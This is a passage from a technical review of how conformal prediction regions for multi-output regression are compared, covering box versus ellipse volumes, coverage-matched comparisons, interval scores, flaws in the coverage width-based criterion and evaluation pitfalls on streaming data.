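|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.33 |
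| 16 | 4.59 | 1.15 |

The remedy is to take the d-th root of the volume, which gives the geometric mean of the side lengths:

volume^(1/d) = exp(average of the logarithms of the d lengths).

The ratio of two such roots is 1.10 in every row of the first comparison, so it no longer depends on the number of outputs. The mean log length gives the same information.

Neither the volume nor its root shows how long each side is. A temperature interval of 46 °C and a wind interval of 1.2 km/h give the same area, and the same square root, as intervals of 4.6 °C and 12 km/h. With ordinary continuous errors, the joint coverage requirement limits how much a short interval can offset a long one, because a wind interval of 1.2 km/h would miss most outcomes. But an output that the model predicts almost perfectly can have a tiny interval without losing coverage, and this can offset a uselessly long interval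 for another output. Reporting each output's interval length next to its coverage shows whether this has happened.

### Boxes and ellipses

Other shapes can contain the same share of outcomes as a box in a smaller volume. Suppose two errors are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. For 90% joint coverage, a square needs 94.9% coverage per output, so each side runs from −1.95 to 1.95 and the area is 15.2. A disc with the same joint coverage has a radius of 2.15 and an area of 14.5, only 5% smaller.

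Correlation between the errors widens the gap between the area of the box and that of the ellipse. At a correlation of 0.9, the likely pairs of errors lie close to a diagonal line, and an ellipse stretched along that line reaches 90% joint coverage with an area of only 6.3. Joint coverage can't exceed the coverage of either output, so each side of a 90% box must be at least as long as a 90% interval, or 3.29, which makes the area at least 10.8. The square that reaches 90% joint coverage has an area of about 12.9, roughly twice that of the ellipse. Much of the extra area is in two corners where one error is large and positive and the other large and negative, which almost never happens.

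| Region with 90% joint coverage | Independent errors | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| Disc or ellipse | 14.5 | 6.3 |

Even when errors are uncorrelated, boxes become less efficient as the number of outputs grows. For 16 independent Gaussian errors, a cube with 90% joint coverage has 26 times the volume of a ball with the same coverage. The 16th root of this ratio is only 1.23, equivalent to making each side of a box 23% longer.

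The conformal score determines the shape of the prediction region. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that measuring the error vector with a p-norm gives regions that are balls in that norm. Euclidean distance (p = 2) gives a round ball, and the largest absolute error (p = ∞) gives a cube. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes MVCS, a method that also learns a matrix for each input to stretch and rotate the ball. Training minimises the volume, and conformal calibration keeps the average coverage valid.

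A box has extra volume, but it gives one interval per output, which a user can read and act on separately. A grid operator can use the wind interval without looking at the temperature. With an ellipse, the range of plausible wind speeds depends on the temperature, and with 16 outputs nobody can picture the region. Converting the ellipse to separate intervals removes its volume advantage. In this example, the smallest box around either the disc or the ellipse runs from −2.15 to 2.15 on each side and has an area of 18.4, which is larger than the square's.

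### The smallest possible region

The smallest region with a given coverage consists of all points where the probability density is above some threshold, which is called a density level set. If a region instead included a point where outcomes are rare and left out a point where they are common, swapping a small patch around the first point for a patch with the same probability around the second would reduce the volume and keep the coverage. For Gaussian errors the level sets are ellipses, so the ellipse is the smallest region here. For an outcome with two likely values, a level set can be two separate pieces.

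When the distribution depends on the inputs and each kind of case must have 90% coverage, each kind needs its own density threshold. If only the average coverage has to be 90%, a single threshold for all cases gives the smallest average volume.

| Rule | Calm days: length | Calm days: coverage | Stormy days: length | Stormy days: coverage | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own threshold for each kind of day | 1.64 °C | 90% | 6.58 °C | 90% | 4.11 °C |
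| One threshold for all days | 2.16 °C | 97% | 5.50 °C | 83% | 3.83 °C |

The single threshold reduces the mean length by 7% because raising coverage takes less extra length on calm days than on stormy days. It also leaves users with too many misses on stormy days. Comparing methods by mean length therefore favours those that shift their misses to the hard cases. The median can give the opposite ranking. If most days are calm, the median length is that of a calm day, when the rule with equal coverage has the shorter interval.

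### How close split conformal prediction comes to the minimum

*On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (Le Bars and Humbert, 2025) studies how much longer split conformal intervals are than the shortest valid ones. It considers a single output and intervals of constant length, from f(x) − t to f(x) + t, where f is the model. For a fixed model, the shortest valid interval sets t to the 1 − α quantile of the absolute error. The calibration step in split conformal prediction estimates this quantile, with a slight upward adjustment for safety.

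Their bound on the excess length holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets:

length ≤ shortest possible length + 2L·(1/n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)))^γ.

Here n is the number of calibration cases, and L and γ describe how quickly the quantiles of the error change near the chosen level, with γ = 1 for a smooth distribution. The bound requires enough independent calibration cases. The paper states that the excess shrinks like n^(−γ), but in its formula the excess shrinks like n^(−γ/2). Under the formula, quadrupling the calibration set halves the excess in the smooth case.

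The bound comes from a simpler statement. With the same probability, the interval is no longer than the ideal interval at a slightly higher level, 1 − α + (1 − α)/n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 1,000 calibration cases, a 90% interval and δ = 0.05, that level is 94.4%. If the errors are Gaussian, the interval is then at most 16% longer than the ideal 90% interval. The beta distribution of true coverage gives a tighter bound. In the same example, 95% of calibration sets produce intervals no more than about 5% too long.

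The model itself can also be improved. Ordinary training minimises the mean squared error, which makes the model predict the mean. The mean is the best centre for the interval when the errors are symmetric, have a single peak and don't depend on the inputs, but otherwise a different centre can be better. Suppose a delivery is never early and its delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one day. A 90% interval centred on the mean runs from −0.30 to 2.30 days, which includes impossible negative delays. Moving the centre to 1.15 days gives an interval from 0 to 2.30, which is 12% shorter and has the same coverage.

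Le Bars and Humbert therefore propose EffOrt, which trains the model to minimise the 1 − α quantile of its absolute errors, using a smooth approximation so that gradient descent works. They then calibrate as usual, so the coverage guarantee still holds. The method's bound has an extra term for the training step, which grows with the complexity of the class of models. Since this term is usually larger than the calibration term, they recommend using more data for training than for calibration.

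Le Bars and Humbert tested EffOrt on simulated linear data with 1,000 cases each for training, calibration and testing, and repeated the experiment 50 times. With Gaussian noise, its 90% intervals were about as long as those from ordinary least squares and outlier-resistant linear regression. With skewed mixture noise, heavy-tailed noise and a combination of the two, its intervals were shorter than those from ordinary least squares. They leave the extension to several outputs for future work.

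### Sharing the error rate among outputs

The boxes in the copula experiments used the same level for every output. Schlembach, Smirnov and Winands (2025), in *Dynamic Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, instead search for the division of the joint error rate among outputs that minimises the volume of the box while preserving joint coverage.

Giving outputs different coverage levels can shrink the hyper-rectangle when their error distributions differ. Suppose two outputs have independent errors, one standard Gaussian and the other from a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails. At a joint level of 90%, equal levels mean 94.9% coverage for each output. The half-lengths are then 1.95 and 4.24, and the area is 33.1. At high coverage, each extra percentage point lengthens the heavy-tailed output's interval a lot. Lowering that output's level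 to 92.3% and raising the Gaussian one to 97.5% keeps joint coverage at 90% and shrinks the area by 8%, to 30.4. At this optimum, a further small shift would lengthen one side by as large a percentage as it shortened the other.

If the errors are perfectly dependent, joint coverage equals the lowest per-output coverage, so any output with a higher level has a longer interval than necessary, and equal levels are best. This fits the results of Schlembach and colleagues on synthetic and real data, where their method kept the nominal coverage and produced smaller boxes than existing methods when the scores of different outputs were weakly or unevenly correlated.

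*CONTRA* (2026) describes a related approach for quantile regression. Its score measures how far the true value lies outside each end of the raw interval, multiplies each distance by a weight, and takes the largest result. A small weight lets that end of the interval move further out. One way to set the weights is to minimise the average volume over the calibration set. The coverage guarantee holds for any weights fixed in advance, so tuning them on separate data preserves it.

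Minimising volume can conflict with balancing miss rates across outputs. In the example above, the smallest box misses the heavy-tailed output 7.7% of the time and the Gaussian one 2.5%, so it is the wrong choice if the heavy-tailed output is more important.

### Volumes on 29 datasets

Rousseau and Messoudi's September 2026 paper contains one of the widest comparisons of box volumes, covering 29 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs and 154 to 50,000 cases. Each run used 60% of the data for training a random forest of 100 trees, 15% for calibration and 25% for testing. Rousseau and Messoudi averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

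They compared their own regions with boxes from the largest raw error, from Sampson and Chan's method and from Fan and Sesia's standardised errors. Their score scales each output's error by a percentile. They enclose the resulting region in either an outer box or a "staircase", a union of up to 2^d overlapping boxes. In each of these overlapping boxes, some outputs' errors may exceed their percentiles while the rest stay within them. Both the outer box and the staircase guarantee joint coverage if no percentile is zero.

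The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the volume at the 90% level for six of the datasets. The outer box and the staircase use the 90th percentile. The ranks compare seven methods, including two more versions of the staircase, and are averaged over all 29 datasets.

| Dataset | Outputs | Calibration cases | Largest raw error | Sampson and Chan | Fan and Sesia | Outer box | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
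| House prices | 2 | 3,241 | 11.17 | 5.23 | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| Births-2 | 4 | 1,500 | 12.45 | 3.14 | 3.51 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| River flow (rf1) | 8 | 1,350 | 5.56 | 3.54 | 4.51 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| Water quality | 14 | 159 | 12.76 | 13.61 | 12.47 | 13.34 | 13.21 |
| oes10 | 16 | 60 | 56.80 | 55.90 | 54.25 | 53.72 | 53.41 |
| scm1d | 16 | 1,470 | 44.28 | 43.93 | 43.89 | 43.88 | 43.87 |
| Mean rank | | | 5.66 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 3.83 | 2.03 |

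The staircase had the best mean rank and the smallest volume on 12 datasets. Among the single boxes, the outer box ranked best. Ranks don't reflect the size of the differences, which are often tiny. On scm1d, the staircase's advantage over Sampson and Chan's boxes is 0.06 in log volume, equivalent to shortening each side of a box by less than 1%.

Sampson and Chan's method splits the calibration data in two, which lengthens the sides of its boxes more when there is less data. On oes10, with only 60 calibration cases, the sides are on average 37% longer than those of the outer box. On scm1d, which also has 16 outputs but has 1,470 calibration cases, they are 0.7% longer. Fan and Sesia's boxes have sides 35% longer than the outer box on the river-flow data and 13% shorter on the water-quality data. Their method uses the mean and standard deviation, which are sensitive to outliers, and this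 may explain the river-flow result.

The staircase improves on the outer box mainly when calibration data are scarce. The two regions differ only because the unknown new error could shift each percentile slightly, and this shift shrinks with more data. The staircase has half the volume of the outer box on oes10 and the same volume on house prices. It is harder to read, because the user gets several overlapping boxes instead of one. Removing redundant boxes leaves about two of four when there are two outputs, and fewer than 33 of 65,536 when there are 16.

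In Rousseau and Messoudi's results, the staircase's advantage over the largest raw error depends much more on how different the outputs' units are than on the number of outputs. They report that the advantage grows consistently with the number of outputs, but the largest gap in log volume is on Births-2, which has 4 outputs, and the gap on house prices, with 2 outputs, is fourteen times the gap on scm1d, with 16. On water quality, the largest raw error gave the smaller region.

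They also tried the 80th percentile, which gave the staircase a mean rank of 3.31. In a third version, they chose the percentile so that the starting box contained 90% of the calibration cases, which amounts to a conformally valid form of the empirical copula. Its mean rank was 4.69.

### Where joint coverage fell short

At the 90% level, average joint coverage was between 88% and 95% in all but six of the 203 combinations of method and dataset. The worst result was 78.9%, for the staircase with the 80th percentile on Births-2. The random forest predicted one of the four outputs almost perfectly. More than 80% of its calibration errors on that output were exactly zero, so the 80th percentile was zero too. Because the score scales each side of the box from its percentile, that side had zero length at any finite scale, and the box missed every case with any error on that output. Such a box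 has zero volume, but the reported log volume is 3.99, so the calculation must have handled these cases in some special way.

Rousseau and Messoudi call this the one exception at the 90% level and recommend percentiles at least as high as the nominal coverage. With the 90th percentile, coverage on Births-2 was 90.5%. But their results include other shortfalls. The same version of the staircase covered 85.4% on a small solar-flare dataset with three outputs. On a larger one, the staircase with the 90th percentile covered 87.0% and the outer box 87.2%. An average over 20 splits of the larger dataset has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so chance doesn't explain those two shortfalls.

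The recommended fix works for one output. If the 90th percentile of its errors is zero, then at least 90% of those errors are zero, and a side of zero length misses at most about 10% of cases. If two outputs have zero-length sides and miss on different cases, the hyper-rectangle can miss more than 10% of cases. This may have happened on the solar-flare data. A user can check for it by counting the calibration errors that are exactly zero for each output.

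### Boxes against flexible regions

Dheur and colleagues compared nine conformal methods on 13 datasets, with 2 to 16 outputs and 2,048 calibration cases each. The methods started from the same predictive model, a normalizing flow, which learns an invertible transformation from simple random noise to the outputs. The results were similar when the predictive model was a random forest or a mixture of Gaussians.

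Two of the methods produce boxes, one by taking the largest quantile-regression score across the outputs and the other by using Sun and Yu's copula method. Both gave larger regions than the two methods based on density level sets. The method with a separate density threshold for each input had the smallest median volume, and the method with one threshold for all inputs had the smallest mean volume, as the example of calm and stormy days would suggest. The single-threshold method was among the worst at keeping coverage equal across inputs.

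Flexible shapes don't always make prediction regions smaller. One method draws 100 samples from the model and puts a ball of the same radius around each. The balls can follow any pattern in the data, but this method tended to produce the largest regions of all. The random placement of the samples adds noise, and in many dimensions the samples lie far apart, so the balls have to be large.

The comparison probably understates somewhat how well boxes can perform. The normalizing flow doesn't provide quantiles for individual outputs, so Dheur and colleagues estimated them from samples. Their simpler box method also extends every output's interval by the same absolute amount, whereas Sampson and Chan's extends each in proportion to its length.

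Volume is harder to measure for the flexible shapes than for a box, whose volume is the product of its side lengths. The volume of a density level set usually has no formula, so Dheur and colleagues estimate it by drawing samples from the model's predictive distribution, adding up one over the density for each sample inside the region, and dividing by the total number of samples. The estimate is correct on average, and in a Gaussian test case it stayed close to the true volume with 100 samples.

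The box methods were the fastest in a comparison that left out the time needed to draw the samples for their quantiles. Methods that draw samples for each case typically took 100 to 200 times as long as those that don't. The box methods also need only a separate model for each output, while the level-set methods need a model of the joint density.

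## Comparing methods on coverage and volume together

Rousseau and Messoudi's boxes mostly had between 88% and 95% joint coverage at a 90% target. Differences of that size change the volume of a box with many sides much more than the length of a single interval. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, lowering coverage from 90% to 88% shortens a single interval by 5.5%. With 16 outputs, it shortens each side by only 2.4% but reduces the volume by 32%. Under the same assumptions, a difference of 0.7 percentage points in coverage would be enough to produce the staircase's whole advantage over Sampson and Chan's boxes on scm1d.

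A method with higher coverage and smaller boxes than another is better. If the method with smaller boxes also covers less, the two measurements conflict. Suppose method A's 90% temperature intervals cover 92% of outcomes and average 6.0 °C in length, while method B's cover 88% and average 5.5 °C. If A's errors are Gaussian, shortening its intervals until they also cover 88% would reduce their average length to 5.3 °C, so A is better because its intervals are shorter than B's at the same coverage.

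### Copula volumes at a nominal 90%

In their 2021 copula experiments, Messoudi and colleagues also measured the median volume of the test boxes on standardised data at the 90% joint level. The last two columns of the table give the ratio of the independent copula's volume to the empirical copula's, and the d-th root of that ratio.

| Dataset | Outputs | Independent | Gumbel | Empirical | Volume ratio | Ratio per side |
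|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| music origin | 2 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 29.0 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| indoor loc | 3 | 0.170 | 0.0954 | 0.0869 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| scpf | 3 | 5.10 | 3.06 | 2.39 | 2.1 | 1.29 |
| sgemm | 4 | 0.00117 | 0.000256 | 0.000220 | 5.3 | 1.52 |
| rf1 | 8 | 0.0118 | 0.00552 | 0.00361 | 3.3 | 1.16 |
| rf2 | 8 | 0.00256 | 0.000748 | 0.000700 | 3.7 | 1.18 |
| scm1d | 16 | 34,900 | 12,800 | 1,150 | 30 | 1.24 |
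| scm20d | 16 | 5,430,000 | 180,000 | 41,400 | 131 | 1.36 |

On scm20d, the independent copula's median box has about 131 times the volume of the empirical copula's, which is equivalent to each side being 1.36 times as long. The ratio of 131 is rough because the volumes vary a lot between folds (±4.43 million for the independent copula). The ratio per side is much more stable, since doubling the volume ratio would raise it by only 4%. The difference per side is largest on sgemm, which has only four outputs.

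These ratios don't show that the empirical copula builds more efficient boxes. All three copulas give every output the same level u. For one fitted model, the half-length of side j is

qⱼ(u) × (exp(μⱼ) + β),

where qⱼ(u) is the calibration threshold at level u and the bracket is the predicted difficulty, which doesn't depend on the copula. Choosing a copula therefore amounts to choosing u. Raising u lengthens every side for every input, so the boxes form one nested family, and a larger box contains every outcome that a smaller one contains. The difficulty factors cancel when one volume is divided by another, so the ratio between two copulas is the same for every test case.

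The difference in volume therefore comes from a difference in coverage. If the normalised errors on scm20d were Gaussian, a side 1.36 times as long would correspond to per-output coverage of 99.3% instead of 95.5%. A user could then get the empirical copula's boxes from the independent copula by asking for a joint level of 0.955¹⁶, or about 48%. The empirical copula uses the dependence between errors to find a suitable level, which helps a user who asks for 90% and doesn't adjust the level afterwards. Messoudi and colleagues conclude that it uses the dependence to construct better intervals, but at equal coverage the two copulas give the same boxes and so the same volumes.

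The music origin row doesn't fit this explanation. The Gumbel copula never gives a higher level than the independent copula, so with the same fitted model its boxes can't be larger, yet its median volume is 31.9, compared with 19.7 for the independent copula. Messoudi and colleagues also describe the three calibration curves for this dataset as almost overlapping, which would imply nearly equal volumes. They may have trained the networks separately for each copula, or the row may contain errors, since the empirical copula's entry is also 29.0 in the coverage results.

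### Two ways to match coverage

The simplest remedy is to plot size against empirical coverage. For each method, the evaluator builds intervals at many nominal levels and measures coverage and size on the same test cases. For boxes, the median log volume is a suitable size measure. The plot leaves out the nominal level, so covering less than that level does not make a method look better. At the coverage a user needs, the method with the lower curve is more efficient. For any one fitted model, the three copulas would have the same curve.

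The curves of different models can cross. Suppose model A's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and model B's errors (in °C) follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Coverage | Model A: length | Model B: length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 80% | 3.8 °C | 3.3 °C |
| 90% | 4.9 °C | 4.7 °C |
| 95% | 5.9 °C | 6.4 °C |
| 99% | 7.7 °C | 11.7 °C |

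Model B is better up to the 90% level and worse from 95% upwards, so comparing the models at one level can't show which is more efficient in general.

The alternative is to adjust each method to the same coverage before the test. The evaluator sets aside tuning data, raises or lowers each method's nominal level until it covers 90% of the tuning cases, and then measures the volume of its prediction regions on the test cases. The tuning data must be separate from the test data because a user has to fix the level before seeing the outcomes. Split conformal calibration makes this adjustment for any method that reduces each case to one score.

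Coverage on the test cases will still differ slightly by chance. When two methods are tested on the same cases, only the cases where one hits and the other misses contribute to the difference. If A alone hits b cases and B alone hits c cases out of m, the difference in coverage is (b − c)/m. If the cases are independent and the methods have equal true coverage, the standard deviation of this difference is about √(b + c)/m. With 1,000 cases, b = 30 and c = 20, the difference is 1.0 percentage point and its standard deviation is about 0.7 points, so the two methods may well have the same true coverage.

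### The interval score

Matching coverage takes extra data or a sweep over many levels. The interval score instead combines length and misses in one number. Winkler introduced it in 1972, and Gneiting and Raftery treated it in 2007 as part of a general theory of scoring rules. For an interval from l to u at the level 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the interval),

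where the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, 2/α is 20. The temperature interval from 13.9 °C to 20.1 °C scores 6.2 if the temperature is 18.0 °C. If it reaches 20.6 °C, the miss of 0.5 °C adds 10, for a score of 16.2.

The score is proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true quantiles. Raising the upper end u by a tiny amount always lengthens the interval by that amount. It also reduces the penalty by 2/α times that amount, but only if the true value lies above u. The change therefore improves the expected score as long as P(Y > u) is greater than α/2, and the best u leaves α/2 of the probability above it. By the same argument, the best lower end leaves α/2 below it, so the best interval is the central one with 1 − α coverage.

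Quantile regression minimises the interval score. It trains on the pinball loss, which for a predicted quantile q at probability τ is τ(y − q) if y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise. Adding the pinball losses of the interval's two ends, at probabilities α/2 and 1 − α/2, and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (Yao and Franklin, 2026) trains boosted decision trees on a smoothed pinball loss to predict fine-particle pollution, including from wildfire smoke, and assesses the intervals by coverage, width and interval score.

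For standard Gaussian errors and a 90% target, the expected scores of intervals from −h to h are as follows.

| Half-width h | Coverage | Length | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 15.96 | 15.96 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| 1.44 | 85% | 2.88 | 1.34 | 4.22 |
| 1.645 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 1.96 | 95% | 3.92 | 0.38 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 6 | 0.02 | 6.02 |

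The interval score is lowest at the correct half-width, but it changes little nearby. Coverage of 85% raises it by 2.4%, and coverage of 95% raises it by 4.2%. Undercoverage therefore raises the score slightly less here than equal overcoverage, even though the score weights each unit of miss 20 times as heavily as each unit of length. A method with a better point forecast can easily make up a 2.4% disadvantage, so the lowest score doesn't guarantee adequate coverage, and evaluators still need to report coverage beside it.

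The interval score also corrects a fault in comparisons by mean length. In the example of calm and stormy days, the rule with a single density threshold had the shorter mean length. If the two kinds of day are equally common, that rule has an expected interval score of 5.43, compared with 5.16 for the rule with 90% coverage on each kind of day. The ranking reverses because the expected interval score is lowest when every case gets its own correct quantiles.

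*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* proposes a modified score with an extra penalty for undercoverage. The minimum acceptable coverage is the nominal level minus 1.645 binomial standard deviations, or 88.4% for a 90% target and 1,000 test cases. If empirical coverage is lower, the score multiplies the miss penalties by exp(2ρ), where ρ is the shortfall below the minimum divided by the share of misses. Gaussian intervals with 80% coverage would have an ordinary score of 4.46 and a modified score of 6.97. The multiplier is never below 1 and equals 1 when coverage meets the minimum, so the true quantiles still have the best score on a large test set.

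The paper recommends keeping only the methods with acceptable coverage and then choosing the one with the lowest modified score. However, its minimum acceptable coverage accounts only for chance variation in the test set. With 1,000 test cases, also accounting for chance variation in the calibration set would lower the minimum to 87.8% with 1,000 calibration cases and to 84.9% with 100.

### The interval score with several outputs

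The interval score applies to one interval at a time. For several outputs, an evaluator can average the interval scores if the outputs are in comparable units and every interval has the same α. But this average depends only on each output's own error distribution. For two standard Gaussian errors at α = 0.1, the average is lowest when both intervals run from −1.645 to 1.645. Joint coverage is then 81% if the errors are independent and 90% if they are perfectly dependent, but the average score is the same in both cases.

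With 16 outputs, setting α to 0.1/16 favours Bonferroni boxes, even when the errors are so dependent that a much smaller box has 90% joint coverage. The α that matches a joint target varies with the dependence between errors, which is unknown. If each method used its own α, the scores would not be comparable, because α also sets the penalty.

Adding a fixed penalty λ to the volume each time the box misses does not work, because the optimal coverage then depends on the scale of the errors. For a single Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, λ = 9.7 makes the 90% interval optimal. If the standard deviation doubles with the same λ, the optimal interval covers only 75% of outcomes. The ordinary interval score avoids this problem because its penalty is proportional to the distance of the miss, so length and penalty scale together. For boxes, volume at matched joint coverage remains the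 main comparison, and per-output interval scores can show which outputs have intervals that are too long or miss by a wide margin.

### Evaluation pitfalls in streaming data

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, measured how much common evaluation choices change reported widths. The paper corrects their own June 2026 preprint. The preprint had introduced a method called DASC, which gives more weight to past errors from periods whose data had a similar frequency pattern. The main baseline was adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which changes the significance level after every outcome:

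αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Eₜ),

where Eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. A miss therefore widens the next interval.

The preprint reported that DASC's intervals were 28% narrower than ACI's on household electricity demand and 42% narrower on hourly temperatures. But it centred DASC's intervals on the previous hour's value and the baselines' on the value 24 hours earlier, which is a worse forecast. When Opoku and Banahene gave DASC the same centre as the baselines, the differences fell to 0.0% and 0.9%.

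Matching coverage would not have exposed this error. On electricity, the original DASC intervals covered 90.3% of outcomes and ACI's covered 90.0%. On temperature, DASC covered 96.6% and ACI 89.4%, yet DASC's intervals were narrower. The DASC intervals were better, but the improvement came from the point forecast, not the conformal method. A comparison of interval methods therefore has to hold the point forecast fixed as well. The R package *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) supports this by storing one set of forecasts and errors and passing it to every conformal method. It then reports coverage, width and interval score together, overall, over rolling windows and for each forecast horizon.

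Opoku and Banahene then measured the effects of five pitfalls. They used three real streams (electricity demand, temperature and daily stock market returns), each with three point forecasters, and twelve simulated scenarios. The reference was ACI, with its step size and calibration window chosen by the mean interval score on the first quarter of each stream. Each test changed only one thing. They counted coverage as matched if it changed by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The table gives the range of effects on the real streams, with the two changes of window length on separate rows.

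| Change | Coverage (points) | Width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre DASC on a different forecast | +0.33 to +6.96 | −41.3% to −27.9% | not measured |
| Use a preset step size | −0.60 to +1.06 | −2.3% to +10.3% | −0.8% to +19.8% |
| Stop adding new calibration cases | −10.21 to +0.12 | −26.8% to −0.1% | −0.4% to +27.5% |
| Halve the calibration window | −0.16 to +0.53 | −0.1% to +3.1% | −2.2% to +0.7% |
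| Double the calibration window | −0.27 to +0.18 | −2.9% to +0.7% | 0.0% to +4.9% |
| Use rank (n + 1)(1 − α) instead of n(1 − α) | 0.00 to +0.37 | −0.3% to +1.4% | −2.4% to +0.3% |

Freezing the calibration set changed the results most when the simplest forecaster predicted temperature. Coverage fell by 10.2 points and the interval score rose by 27.5%, although the intervals became 26.8% narrower. The preset step size also did the most harm in this case, making the intervals 10.3% wider while coverage fell by 0.6 points.

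Centring DASC on a different forecast made the electricity intervals 27.9% narrower, while coverage rose by only 0.33 points. The step size and the window length had small effects at matched coverage. The preset step size changed width by between −2.3% and +3.3% in the four combinations where coverage stayed within half a point. Doubling the window never changed coverage by more than half a point, and it changed width by at most 2.9%. For Gaussian errors, half a point of coverage near 90% changes the interval length by 1.5%, so a 1% difference in width may only reflect a difference in coverage, even when coverage matches to within half a point.

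Interval scores can also rank methods differently from widths when coverage is nearly equal. On the stock returns, with the simplest forecaster and the same step size and maximum window for both methods, DASC covered 90.1% with a mean width of 2.46 and ACI covered 89.8% with a mean width of 2.31. DASC's intervals were about 6% wider, but its interval score was lower, at 3.63 against 3.74. Subtracting the widths leaves average miss penalties of 1.17 for DASC and 1.43 for ACI, so DASC's intervals were wider where the extra width prevented or reduced misses. This comparison has no uncertainty estimate, and when ACI used its own tuned step size, the difference in interval score was indistinguishable from zero.

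These effect sizes come from one path per real stream. The researchers also proposed DASC themselves, although their main finding is that it has no width advantage over ACI. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled the differences between methods in blocks, which were one week long for the hourly data, because neighbouring hours are correlated. In a separate comparison of DASC and ACI, some differences in interval score of at most 1.4% became distinguishable from zero with 30-day blocks.

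### The coverage width-based criterion

Khosravi and colleagues proposed a different way to combine coverage and width in 2010, and researchers still use it. Liu and Kok (2026), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, make it their primary measure for bounds on the predictions of Gaussian processes, a type of Bayesian regression model. Their version of the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) is

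CWC = W × (1 + γ·exp(−η(empirical coverage − μ))),

where W is the mean interval length divided by the range of the target, μ is the nominal coverage and η is 50. The factor γ is 0 if empirical coverage is at least μ and 1 if it is lower. Lower values are better.

CWC multiplies the penalty by the width W, so intervals of zero length get a perfect score of 0. This happens even at a 90% target and zero coverage, where the bracket is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. The interval score gives the same intervals 15.96 in the Gaussian example, the worst value in the table. The problem arises only when the length is exactly zero or extremely close to it, since an interval with a length of one millionth of the target's range has a CWC of about 3.5 × 10¹³. It matters most if someone trains a model to minimise CWC, because a model can reach the minimum by giving both ends of every interval the same value. Adding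 the penalty to W instead of multiplying would remove this fault.

The criterion also jumps at the nominal level. With 1,000 test cases and a 90% target, a method with 900 hits has a CWC of W, while one with 899 hits has 2.05W. A perfectly calibrated method gets fewer than 900 hits almost half the time, so its expected CWC is about 1.7W. If the errors are Gaussian, widening the intervals by 6% raises coverage to 92%, which makes a shortfall rare and cuts the expected CWC to about 1.07W. The criterion therefore rewards deliberately overcovering and isn't proper. Changing the product to a sum would not fix this, because the jump would remain. Neither form accounts for how far the true values lie outside the intervals.

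*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* mentions strong theoretical criticism of the CWC and calls it hard to interpret. In Liu and Kok's results, for example, one baseline has a CWC of 1,762 at the 99% level on a series of atmospheric CO₂ measurements. This value could come from intervals that span 30% of the target's range and cover 82% of outcomes, or from intervals that span 3% of the range and cover 77%.

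Their own method's results are also hard to judge from the CWC alone. On the synthetic data, it scores 1.80, 1.50 and 1.35 at the 99%, 95% and 90% levels. These are the best scores among the methods compared, except at 95%, where one baseline scores 1.49. The three scores are proportional to the interval lengths their formula gives, so no undercoverage penalty applied and each CWC is just the normalised width. The intervals were therefore 1.35 to 1.80 times as long as the whole range of the target, and 2.03 to 2.69 times as long on the earthquake data. A constant interval from the smallest to the largest target value would contain every outcome and have a CWC of 1.

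## When correct average coverage hides wrong intervals

A method's average coverage and mean width can both look good even when its intervals are too wide for some kinds of case and too narrow for others. Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs (the easy cases) and 3 for the other half (the hard cases), and the target coverage is 90%. The table compares three ways of setting the intervals, all with 90% average coverage. The half-length is the distance from the prediction to either end of the interval.

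| Intervals | Easy cases: half-length | Easy cases: coverage | Hard cases: half-length | Hard cases: coverage | Mean half-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all cases | 3.85 | about 100% | 3.85 | 80% | 3.85 |
| Correct for each half | 1.64 | 90% | 4.93 | 90% | 3.29 |
| Shortest on average | 2.04 | 96% | 4.22 | 84% | 3.13 |

Split conformal prediction with the absolute error as the score produces the equal-width intervals. With plenty of calibration data, their average coverage is correct at every level, so the calibration curve follows the identity line. But at the 50% level, they cover 72% of the easy cases and 28% of the hard ones.

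Conditional coverage is the coverage at one given input x:

p(x) = P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x).

Only the intervals in the second row have p(x) = 90% for every input. More data doesn't fix the intervals in the other two rows. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* that, under regularity conditions, the conditional coverage of equal-length split conformal intervals converges to a limit that can differ from the nominal level at many inputs.

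### Minimising length shifts errors onto hard cases

The shortest intervals in the table are 5% shorter on average than the correct ones, and they miss four times as many hard cases as easy ones. They follow the single-threshold rule from the calm and stormy days example. When both halves have 90% coverage, the errors are three times as dense at the end of an easy interval as at the end of a hard one, so slightly lengthening the easy intervals adds three times the coverage lost by shortening the hard ones by the same amount.

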